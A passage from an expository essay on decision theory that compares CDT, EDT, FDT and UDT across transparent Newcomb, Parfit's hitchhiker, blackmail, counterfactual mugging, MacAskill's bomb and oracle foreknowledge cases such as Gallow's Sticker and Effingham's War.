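| Only the large box | Only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only the large box | Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both | Only the large box | $0 | No prediction comes true |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under Schwarz's rule, either prediction comes true if a player takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty, and either proves false if the player takes both when it is full and one when it is empty. Some time loops likewise allowed two histories or none. Schwarz's demon can make mistakes, so his version isn't contradictory, but what these players win on average depends on details he leaves out, which is not a problem under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule.

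### After seeing the million

Suppose the predictor follows that rule, is right 99% of the time, and has filled the large box. Under CDT, the player's choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so taking only the large box scores 1,000,000 and taking both scores 1,001,000.

EDT gives exactly the same scores. In the opaque game, taking one box was good news because it made a full box more probable. Now she can see that the box is full, and

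P(full | she sees it full and takes one) = P(full | she sees it full and takes both) = 1.

Her act can't be evidence about something she already knows, so the options differ only by the extra $1,000. She is in the same position as the friend in Gallow's example, who looks into the boxes and hopes that the chooser takes both.

A follower of EDT would therefore pay not to look. A blindfold that turns the game back into the opaque version raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that she can expect to lose by learning more.

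FDT handles the observation differently. It treats what she does on seeing a full box as one output of her procedure, and what she does on seeing an empty box as another. Seeing the million tells her which output she is now fixing, but she keeps the histories with an empty box in her calculation. Let q be the probability that she would take both on seeing an empty box. Then

F(one when full) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10 × q

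F(both when full) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990 × q.

So she leaves the $1,000 behind. When she supposes that her procedure outputs "take both" for a full box, she also supposes that the predictor foresaw this and probably left the box empty. In most of the histories that determine this score, she sees an empty box, and her procedure's output for an empty box decides what she does. If the predictor were perfect, there would be no possible history in which she sees the million and takes both.

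Schwarz objects that this is a strange way to evaluate an act. In ordinary English, "if she took both, she would take both" is trivially true, yet FDT can score an act using histories in which she doesn't perform it. He recommends asking only what would happen if FDT gave a different output, and no longer asking what would happen if she acted differently.

Before anyone looks into the boxes, the four policies have these averages:

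| Policy | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 |
| One box either way | $990,000 |
| Both boxes either way | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 |

FDT leads to the best of these policies, since taking both boxes when one is empty doesn't affect the prediction. CDT and EDT lead to the policy worth $11,000.

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few one-boxers were using EDT. Many agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both were transparent. They thought of one-boxing as a commitment that would bring the million. Schwarz points out that someone who has bound herself in advance no longer has a decision to make.

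### The ride out of the desert

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

At the cash machine, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. She is already safe, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. The two policies are worth

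paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

refusing: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000.

FDT recommends paying. Adding 1,001,000 to each figure gives 990,010 and 11,000, the averages for the transparent boxes. The ride corresponds to the million and the fare to the $1,000 left behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that death in the desert is the more vivid image in the hitchhiker case and the abandoned money in the box case, or that cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. If morality is the explanation, the hitchhiker is weaker evidence for FDT than it looks, because a traveller who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word should pay under CDT too. To compare the theories, we have to imagine a traveller who cares only about money and survival, and it is less obvious that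 she should pay.

### A threat that has already arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to blackmail. A blackmailer knows a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program after starting it. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

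A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays on receiving the letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under FDT, she compares two kinds of victim. One kind pays, always gets the letter and loses $1,000. The other refuses, and gets the letter only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs an average of

0.0009 × 1,000,000 = 900 dollars,

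so FDT recommends refusing. It still does so when she is holding the letter and knows that refusing will cost her $999,000 more than paying. If the mistake happened 0.11% of the time, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she should pay.

Schwarz calls such advice "insane". He thinks that someone who could escape ruin with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer should obviously pay, since it is too late to avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

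### Choosing the policy before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the reliance on earlier probabilities explicit. An agent who follows it picks the policy with the highest expected value by the probabilities she had before observing anything, and then acts on it. Abram Demski describes UDT as finding the best strategy for a one-player game, without requiring each later move to be the best from that point on.

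UDT and FDT agree in the cases above, but they can differ if FDT chooses one output at a time. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent wakes up in a red room or a blue one, each with a button that costs $1 to press. A perfect predictor has already given her $10 if she would press in both rooms. Pressing in both is worth $9, pressing in neither is worth nothing, and pressing in only one loses 50 cents on average. If she follows this version of FDT and wakes up in the red room expecting not to press in the blue one, she expects pressing to lose 50 cents on average, so she doesn't press in the red room either. An agent who follows UDT compares whole policies, so she presses in whichever room she wakes up in and ends up with $9. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but they say it makes no difference in their paper.

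Someone who chooses a policy by her earlier probabilities can still act on what she learns. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He objects that if she chose by her earlier probabilities, she would pick avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by those probabilities was to take whichever she turned out to like, which is now hummus. Choosing by earlier probabilities departs from ordinary learning only when her response to one observation affects what happens in histories where she observes something else.

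Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from the forum LessWrong, isolates this effect. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks her for the $100. She first hears of the game when the coin has landed tails. With a perfect predictor, the policies were worth

paying: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

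refusing: 0.

After tails, paying scores −100 under CDT and EDT, so both recommend refusing. FDT and UDT still count the heads branch, so they recommend paying. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas the agent here pays even though she could have won the prize only if the coin had landed heads.

A deterministic fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd, can replace the coin. In that case heads was never possible, although the agent couldn't have known that beforehand. The answer also depends heavily on what she would have thought likely before the offer. If she had thought it equally likely that some other predictor would reward people for refusing, the two possibilities would cancel out and she would have no reason to pay.

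In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based version of CDT that does not condition on certain observations. Barnett considers this an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does.

But choosing a plan doesn't help if the chooser holds the prediction fixed. In a case Schwarz calls Middle Knowledge, a visitor chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a box with $7 in plain view. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and the visitor may take one. A psychologist has predicted which of these the visitor would take and put $10 in it, leaving the other empty. Suppose the visitor thinks she would be equally likely to take either. With the contents held fixed, going right has an expected value of $5 whichever box she plans to take, so the best plan is to go left for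 $7. Yet if she went right, she could expect $10, because the psychologist has foreseen her choice.

### The bomb

MacAskill's main objection is a case in which FDT recommends a loss the agent can foresee. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the simulation chose Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

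CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure output Left, the predictor would almost certainly have put nothing in the box and she would save $100. FDT violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will give her should take the best one. He thinks any acceptable theory should satisfy this principle.

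As with the transparent boxes, the best choice depends on which response the predictor foresaw. A commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. That policy costs $100 only when the predictor errs, and it never kills anyone, so FDT and UDT also recommend Right to someone looking at the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) repairs the case by having the predictor foresee what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

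In the repaired case, people who would take Right nearly always find a bomb and pay to avoid it, while those who would take Left nearly always find an empty box. In advance, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 100 × 10²⁴ dollars. Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The bet was still a good one, and the description of the problem implies that people who would take Left will hardly ever face the bomb. He adds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it.

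The comparison leaves out that the gambler has already lost, whereas the agent can still avoid the bomb. Demski is right about the policy, and MacAskill is right that taking Left will kill her. They disagree about whether she should still act on the probabilities she had before seeing the bomb, and no calculation from those probabilities can settle that.

The case also depends on an error rate that nobody could have good reason to believe. A real person in that room should conclude that the predictor was less reliable than claimed. If the error rate were one in 1,000 and death were as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent disposed to take Left would lose the equivalent of $1,000 on average, and one disposed to take Right would lose about $100, so FDT would recommend Right.

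The commenter who asked about the simulation has another worry. If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the person. If she cares only about herself, she might reason that her choice won't hurt her if she is the simulation, and that she had better take Right if she is the person. UDT ranks entire histories without marking which person in them is "me", so it can't represent this kind of selfishness, which many people probably have.

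### When two machines compute the same function

Applying FDT also requires knowing whether the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation, but if it means "negative", the foreign one computes the negative of each answer. Both readings fit the machine's inner workings equally well, so MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm it runs until someone interprets its output. FDT's advice about a simulation would then depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

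A reader of the blogger Bentham's Bulldog's critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), replies that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation would count the calculators as running the same algorithm with different labels. Demski admits the problem is serious, but thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to decide whether an organism is suffering. This argument will persuade only people who already think minds are computational.

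Near copies are harder for FDT to handle than exact ones. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a predictor's program is unlikely to match the player's reasoning exactly. This brings back the problem of counterpossibles, since nothing settles what a merely similar procedure would have done if hers had given a different output. A natural repair, asking what she would expect on learning that her procedure takes one box, is conditioning again, applied before she observes anything. She would then take one box even when the predictor had only looked at a gene, which is the sort of choice FDT was meant to avoid.

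Demski answers that CDT also has to be given a causal graph, and he doubts that a causal graph is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can jump when almost nothing changes. Suppose a physical process makes people one-box and also puts the money in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process works through someone who examines it, predicts what the player will do and fills the box accordingly. Once this intermediary is sophisticated enough to count as a predictor, FDT recommends taking only one box. Demski replies that every theory's advice switches when one option's score overtakes another's. That answers the objection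 only if the scores change gradually, so FDT must allow dependence to come in degrees, or at least allow agents to be unsure whether it exists.

### Who reaches the city

Suppose 100 travellers who would pay and 100 who would refuse are stranded in the desert, and the driver brings 99 payers and one refuser to the city. Nearly everyone who reaches the cash machine pays, and the refuser ends up $1,000 richer than the rest, but the payers do far better if we count everyone who was stranded. The same disagreement about whom to count arises over rich one-boxers, and Schwarz uses it against the claim that FDT earns more.

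An optimiser might exist because of a similar forecast. If a builder creates only systems that she expects to repay her, nearly all the systems she creates will repay her. Wentworth argues in the same way that a universe with time travel should contain optimisers that destroy time machines. In each case, the selection explains why we find such agents, but it doesn't follow that an existing agent has a reason to behave that way.

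In an example from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone is asleep, and a predictor wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg 30 years later for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is valuable enough, FDT recommends the amputation to people who have already been awake for 30 years.

In Schwarz's case, Procreation, even the agent's own disposition has no effect on whether the situation arises. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would still rather exist than not. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that existing is worth 100 to him, that having children would reduce that value by 30, and that if FDT recommended against children, he would have had an even chance of never being born. FDT then scores having children at 70 and not having them at 50. CDT takes his existence as settled, so it scores the same two options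 at 70 and 100.

A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepts the result and argues that agents who win on average have the children. If each family always followed one theory, the CDT families would die out after a generation. Later observers would meet only followers of FDT, all of them miserable, and the survival of these families would be a poor reason to call their choices wise.

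Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on how she decides. They concede they can't yet define fairness. For example, suppose someone copies a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original would always lose, even though the punishment depends only on what she does. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the idea of fair problems and argues that critics would never scrutinise another theory so harshly.

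MacAskill prefers to evaluate dispositions and acts separately, using CDT for both. On this view, the hitchhiker's best disposition is to pay, even though the act of paying is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be odd if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children for their own good. MacAskill answers that the theory a parent should hope their child follows depends on the world the child will live in, and that a parent shouldn't hope for FDT in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

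Several writers have tried to end the dispute by reclassifying it. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent suggests that FDT is really a way of accurately describing games with good predictors, and that standard methods give the right answer once a game is described this way. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) similarly argues that predictors turn decision theory into game theory, and that this is why the recommended act can look irrational in an unlikely branch. The essay on "commitment theory" proposes making a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This gives FDT's recommendations without calling them rational, but the essay's author thinks the framing fails because it can't avoid the metaphysical questions.

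A commitment made before the driver looks has a causal justification that even Schwarz accepts. A traveller who reaches the city without having made one needs some other reason to pay. The number of payers around her isn't such a reason, and we can't infer from it which theory they follow. If Schwarz were designing a successful agent, he would have it follow CDT and care about other people, and perhaps give it enough pride to refuse blackmail. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks situations like that practically never arise. If it would rather lose $1,000 than cheat the driver, it would pay at the cash machine, as a follower of FDT would.

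## The oracle: deciding when the future is already known

An oracle has seen what actually happens, whereas the predictors in the earlier cases used a brain scan or a lie detector to forecast what somebody would do. Gallow counts a belief about a future event as foreknowledge if the event helps to cause the belief. Most knowledge of the future isn't foreknowledge in this sense. People know that it will snow in Toronto next winter because it snowed in past winters, not because next winter's snow has affected them. An oracle might be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream, as long as its prophecies are generally true and the events they describe cause them.

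David Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and had no firm views about them. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) quotes a 1982 letter in which Lewis wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct breaks down in them.

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can ignore what her act suggests about the boxes, because the act doesn't affect them. But an oracle's news may be about the effects of her act. She can't simply ignore this news, since nobody should bet on a coin toss she knows she will lose. But if she uses the news to settle what each act would lead to, CDT may recommend the same acts as EDT.

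### A bet that is known to lose

In Gallow's case Foreknown Loss, someone can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. She would gain $100 or lose $50. Before she decides, the oracle tells her that the coin will land tails.

Under EDT, betting scores −50 and declining scores 0, so she declines. CDT needs an imaging function, and an obvious way to fill it in is with the coin's chances. In every world, betting would then have a value of

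0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25.

The news changes how probable each world is, but if betting is worth 25 in all of them, the average is still 25. Under this version of CDT, she should make a bet she knows she will lose.

Ned Hall, and later Spencer (2018) in *No Crystal Balls*, say that if she really knows the coin will land tails, the chance of tails is no longer 50%. Spencer puts the chance of heads at zero, so betting scores −50. This preserves the simple rule that people's confidence in an event should match its chance. But it oddly implies that this coin's chance of landing heads differs from that of any other fair coin, even though it has the same weight and gets the same toss.

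Gallow leaves the chance at 50% and changes the imaging function. He first considers a smaller change, which says only that if she does bet, then what would happen if she bet is whatever does happen. Chances still fill in the worlds where she declines. Given the news, she either bets and loses $50, or declines a bet that would have been worth $25:

U(bet) = −50 × P(bet) + 25 × (1 − P(bet)) = 25 − 75 × P(bet).

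Under CDT, she should decline if she thinks the probability that she will bet is more than one-third, but once she is confident that she will decline, she should bet.

His full repair uses the lesson of Morgenbesser's coin. Her decision doesn't affect how the coin lands, so if it lands tails, it would also have landed tails had she bet. Betting therefore loses $50 in every world consistent with the news, and CDT firmly recommends declining.

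This works because the coin is tossed whether or not she bets. In the blog post *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, a time traveller reports that every fair coin tossed today lands tails, then offers a game in which the player herself tosses the coin. Heads wins $2 and tails loses $1. If she declines, there is no result to hold fixed, because the time traveller has seen only the tosses that people made. Tossing therefore scores 0.5 − 1.5 × P(toss), where P(toss) is her own probability that she will toss. On this version of CDT, she should toss if she is confident she won't, and decline if she is confident she will.

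The post argues that Lewis's formula avoids the problem and recommends declining, but Gallow reads Lewis as using the chances. The formula requires a probability for tails even after the chances are settled, and Price thinks Lewis's writings support using either the chance or the oracle's figure.

### When the act changes the chances

Gallow accepts that some cases remain unstable. In Choosing the Chances, someone must toss either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white one, which lands tails two times in three. If she tosses the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she tosses the white one, she wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that the coin she tosses will land tails.

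It is tempting to conclude that she should avoid the bet because the coin will land tails whatever she does. But she doesn't know that. If she tosses the white coin, the prophecy was about the white coin and gives no information about the black one, which would have been worth

2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = 30.

Tossing the black coin therefore scores 30 − 120 × P(black), and tossing the white coin scores 0. CDT favours the white coin if she is more than 25% confident that she will toss the black one, and the black coin otherwise. Under EDT she tosses the white coin. Gallow considers CDT's instability a real fault, but not a new one, since Death in Damascus has the same structure.

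The opposite happens in Pauper's Problem. A pauper will fight in a battle tomorrow. He can spend his life savings on armour, which would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle says that he will survive. Let his life be worth 10 and his savings 1. Then

U(buy) = 9 + P(buy)

U(don't buy) = 11 − 9 × P(buy).

He should buy the armour if he is more than 20% sure that he will buy it, and shouldn't if he is less sure than that. Whichever he does, he can approve of it afterwards, because the armour probably saved his life if he bought it and would have been a waste of money if he didn't.

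In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) quote the part of Lewis's letter that describes this case. Lewis saw "excellent reasons both ways". Under EDT, buying armour scores 10 and not buying it scores 11, so an evidentialist goes into battle without it. Everyone who does so after hearing this prophecy survives and keeps their savings.

But few people who fight without armour hear that they will survive. Suppose 100 paupers would buy armour whatever the oracle told them and another 100 never would. About 90 of the first group hear that they will survive, and only about 10 of the second. Before the oracle speaks, buying is worth 9 on average and not buying is worth 2. UDT compares policies by their value before the news arrives, so it recommends buying the armour. As with the hitchhiker's fare, the dispute is about whether to count everyone who set out or only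 those who got good news.

### The sticker

In Gallow's example Sticker, a woman and her sister each have a gift from Santa under a tree. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The woman wants the toy, and she has a purely decorative sticker that she can put on either gift. The oracle tells her that the gift she marks will be the one with the toy.

| World | Probability before the prophecy | Probability after it |
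|---|---|---|
| She has the toy and marks her own gift | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| She has the toy and marks her sister's | 1/4 | 0 |
| She has the coal and marks her own gift | 1/4 | 0 |
| She has the coal and marks her sister's | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Under standard CDT, she first updates on the prophecy and then supposes the act. After the update, she has the toy with probability 1/2. Moving a sticker doesn't move the toy, so if the toy is worth 1, each act scores 1/2 and she has no reason to prefer either.

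Christopher Hitchcock proposed doing these steps in the opposite order. If we first suppose that she marks her own gift, the first and third rows remain, with probability 1/2 each. Updating on the prophecy then removes the third row, so the act scores 1. If we instead suppose that she marks her sister's gift, the second and fourth rows remain. Updating then removes the second row, so the act scores 0. On Hitchcock's theory, as on EDT, she should therefore mark her own gift.

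The order makes no difference when the evidence concerns only things the act can't affect. But here the prophecy is about the marked gift, and she decides which gift that is.

Gallow sides with standard CDT. As in No Difference, he thinks the opposite intuition comes from confusing control over what to believe with control over the world, and that it fades for anyone who can see inside the gifts. A separate mistake is to rely on a backtracking counterfactual, a statement of how the past would have had to differ for the present to differ. The prophecy is an effect of where the woman puts the sticker, and she can't hold the effects of her act fixed while supposing a different act. The backtracking argument does this when it assumes that the oracle would still have promised a toy if she had marked her sister's gift, and concludes that Santa must then have given the toy to her sister. It keeps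 the prophecy fixed because the prophecy came first. FDT gives the same advice as CDT here, as long as Santa didn't model her reasoning.

Sticker also limits one defence of EDT. In Cheryl's banana, EDT and CDT agreed once Cheryl thought of her choice as an intervention. Some philosophers have concluded that the two theories disagree only about whether choices are interventions. But even if nothing caused the woman to mark her own gift, marking it would still be evidence that she had the toy, because she has heard the prophecy. Gallow concludes that the theories disagree about how to choose, regardless of what causes choices.

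Reuben Stern offers a third method, which holds the foreknown fact fixed while supposing each act. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle reports that a future test will find the smoker's lungs black. Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow replies that if nothing else is likely to blacken her lungs, they will be black because she smoked, and she could have prevented it. Gallow also applies the method to a choice between $1 and $100, where the oracle says that the chooser will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds this fixed, she will be $100 richer even if she takes the $1, so Stern's theory permits her to take it.

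### Making causes follow the evidence

Price thinks foreknowledge reveals a deeper problem for causalists. In his main example, God offers someone a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Satan, who can see the future, adds that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. The expected values of betting on heads and tails are $50 and $25 if she uses the fair coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 if she uses Satan's figures.

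Lewis held that people should normally match their confidence to the known chances, but he made an exception for news from the future. Here, that exception favours betting on tails. Price then gives the bettor the option of not betting. Satan's information is now about what happens *if* she bets, and causal decision theory (CDT) is supposed to ignore what an act is merely evidence for. Price argues that Lewis's CDT must therefore go back to treating heads and tails as equally likely, and recommend heads. It would be strange if being allowed to refuse a free bet changed which bet was better.

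CDT doesn't have to return to even odds, however. It uses her overall confidence in tails, which depends on her probability b of betting:

P(tails) = 0.99 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b).

Tails is the better bet if this is above 2/3, which means b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be almost certain to make it, and CDT then agrees with Satan's figures.

Price's next version is harder to answer. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and a transparent box contains $1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box, and heads for 99% of those who take both. This is Newcomb's problem with a coin in place of the predictor, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

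Hall treats chance as an expert whose opinion always reflects the available evidence, so that chance and reasonable confidence can't differ. Price proposes to treat causation the same way. On his view, EviCausalism, an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert deliberator would take the act to change the outcome's probability. It follows that taking one box causes the million to be there, in this game and in the original one, so CDT and EDT both recommend one box. The causalist usually tells a rich one-boxer that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. On Price's view this is false, because the opaque box would then have been empty.

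An obvious objection is that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer, in which case refusing a cigarette wouldn't remove the gene. Price answers by imagining that a lottery decides who smokes. People assigned not to smoke would have the gene as often as anyone else, so a careful deliberator ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer. If a lottery decided who took one box and the one-boxers still got rich, she should act on that correlation. An oracle that sees the future could foresee the lottery's result, but a predictor that scans brains probably couldn't. In that case, EviCausalism would recommend taking two boxes against an ordinary brain-scanner, where FDT recommends taking one.

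The test is less decisive in Sticker. If a lottery places the sticker after the oracle has promised a toy, the marked gift will always contain the toy. But if we also count the Christmases on which the oracle says that the marked gift contains coal, her own gift contains the toy only half the time when it is marked. The correlation comes from looking only at the Christmases with one kind of prophecy, just as admitting only certain patients made two unrelated conditions correlated in a hospital.

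Price lets his opponents keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but asks why causes in that sense should guide choices when the evidence favours a different choice. Gallow would answer that an act is worth choosing only for what it would bring about, but this will not persuade evidentialists, who already reject that view.

### Faking a catastrophe

Foreknowledge usually comes through evidence, which somebody may be able to tamper with. In War, a case from a 2020 book by the philosopher Nikk Effingham, his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past, but Effingham's friends could use torture or hypnosis to convince him that a war had happened, poison him with radioactive polonium, and send him back to deliver the message. The history would be consistent, and everyone else would live. Effingham thinks this would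 be rational.

Suppose that war would ordinarily have a probability of 1%, and that the dying visitor appears if there is a war or a deception, and never otherwise. Let the war cost 1,000 and the deception cost 10. If the friends do nothing, the visitor's message must be true. If they deceive him, he would have appeared anyway, so his message is no evidence of war. EDT therefore gives

V(deceive) = −10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −20

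V(do nothing) = −1,000.

Hitchcock's order of operations gives the same figures. If CDT holds fixed whether war is coming and assigns war a probability p, deceiving him scores −1,000 × p − 10 and doing nothing scores −1,000 × p. Deceiving him scores 10 lower whatever p is, so it looks like the sticker case, though much crueler.

Effingham argues that causalists should favour the deception too. He starts with a bet, at ten million to one, that a time traveller will kill his own grandfather before his parent is conceived. Nobody should take the bet, even though the traveller's health and determination make success look likely. The conditional that matters for choice is therefore "if he tried, he would fail", even if only a freak accident could stop him. Effingham infers that when we judge what would happen, we should prefer any possible history, however strange, to an impossible one.

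In Effingham's case Plague, an agent can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine, and only an extremely unlikely virus could kill the enemy before he activates it. Effingham says that if the journey is impossible, tricking the enemy makes the virus strike, and so counts as a cause of it or as something just as good as a cause. Wentworth's prediction that dangerous projects would mysteriously fail relied on similar reasoning.

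Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this doesn't extend to Effingham's other cases. In one, a newspaper from the future reports that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue. A searcher has a pair of hedge clippers and sees that everyone around her has two thumbs. If she keeps both of hers, she can't be the finder. But cutting one off helps bring about the discovery only if she would then find the statue, and another one-thumbed person might find it instead. If she also knew that nobody else would have one thumb, she could work out that she would be the finder. She could then search as usual and expect to lose a thumb in some accident before she found the statue.

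They think the same reply works for War, but it seems weaker there. Peace is the ordinary course of events in the example above, so if the friends faked the evidence, peace would probably result. A causalist who rejects the deception must hold that the war is causally independent of it. That is reasonable if the missiles are already on their way, but less clearly so if the visitor's arrival somehow limits which histories can follow, as it would in a post-selected loop.

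Bourne and Caddick Bourne also conclude, more generally, that Newcomb-like cases can't show which decision theory is correct. They compare a two-boxer to someone who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder and immediately falls over. He looks absurd, but he hasn't reasoned badly. One-boxers look equally absurd when they walk away from $1,000. This fairly describes the stalemate over Newcomb's problem, but they extend it to a person who sticks to the known chances whatever the oracle says, and who they think may be rational. In Foreknown Loss, such a person pays $50 for a bet that the oracle has told her will lose. Gallow and Spencer disagree about the coin's chance, but both regard advice to take the bet as terrible.

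### Which futures can an optimiser foresee?

The friends in War hear about a future they want to avoid. According to the principle of satisfying foreknowledge, an optimiser can't foresee an act and result of its own that it would want to change, because it would then do something else and the prophecy would be false. If it does foresee its act and the result, every alternative must look worse to it.

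Suppose a woman knows that one of three boxes contains $100 and the others are empty. The oracle tells her that she will open box 1 and find nothing. Each of the other boxes now has an even chance of containing the money, so each is worth $50 to her. She will open one of them instead, so the prophecy can't be true. But suppose the other boxes contain $100 and a bomb, and she doesn't know which is which. She would then rather open an empty box than risk the bomb, so the oracle could truthfully tell her that she will. The future she foresees has to be acceptable given what she knows, but it may be far from the best available.

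The principle is close to a requirement that the foreseen choice be ratifiable, so it rules out foretelling either journey in Death in Damascus. In a variant by Gallow, a fairy godmother has left cake in whichever city she predicts the traveller will visit, and an oracle could foretell either journey.

The principle assumes that the agent hears and believes the prophecy before acting, and that the prophecy concerns something the agent could change. A seismologist, for example, can foresee an earthquake that she would like to prevent but cannot. The principle also assumes that the prophecy is about the event itself. The friends in War could accept that the visitor's message was real and still try to make it false.

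The claim that "every alternative must look worse" is also too strong. In Sticker, a follower of CDT is indifferent between the gifts, so the oracle could correctly foresee that she would mark her own. The argument supports only the claim that no alternative looks better.

The agent must also reliably do what looks best. Gallow imagines an oracle telling someone that she will take $1 instead of $100. She should still take the $100, but people often act against their better judgement, and the oracle may have seen her do so. An accident can also bring about the foretold outcome. In Bourne and Caddick Bourne's example, a player tries to take both of Newcomb's boxes, but a mishap leaves her with only one, as a record from the future showed. Even an optimiser that never made mistakes could be unlucky, as Tim is when his gun jams.

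If a follower of EDT is completely certain of the prophecy, every act except the prophesied one has probability zero and gets no score, so she will do whatever the oracle says, however bad it is. The principle therefore requires an agent who can evaluate acts she is certain she won't perform, as CDT allows. Gallow adds that someone who starts to take the $100 should lose confidence in the prophecy and conclude that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it said.

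Price makes a stronger claim, that a deliberating agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could know beforehand, because she could always act to break the correlation. This would rule out welcome prophecies as well as unwelcome ones. But someone who hears that she will take the $100 has no reason to prove the oracle wrong, and her ability to do so doesn't make the prophecy false.

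When all the premises hold, the oracle may have no prophecy it can truthfully give. Suppose a woman can press a red button or a green one, and wins $10 if she presses the one the oracle didn't name. She will press whichever button it doesn't name, so either prophecy would be false. The oracle can avoid the problem by keeping quiet or by saying only that she will press a button. It could also announce a probability. If the prize for each button is $10 times the announced probability that she will press the other, then announcing 1/2 makes both buttons worth $5, and she might as well toss a coin. If she does, the announcement is true, but it doesn't tell her which button she will press.

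A mistaken belief can have the same effect. If all three boxes are empty but the woman believes that one contains $100, telling her which empty box she will open makes her open a different one. The oracle would have to tell her that they are all empty.

A follower of EDT can also produce such a case in Sticker. Suppose the oracle must tell her whether the gift she marks contains the toy or the coal. If she hears "toy", she marks her own gift, and if she hears "coal", she marks her sister's, because each choice then indicates that her own gift contains the toy.

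| Who has the toy | If the oracle says "toy", the marked gift contains | If the oracle says "coal", the marked gift contains |
|---|---|---|
| She does | the toy | the coal |
| Her sister does | the coal | the toy |

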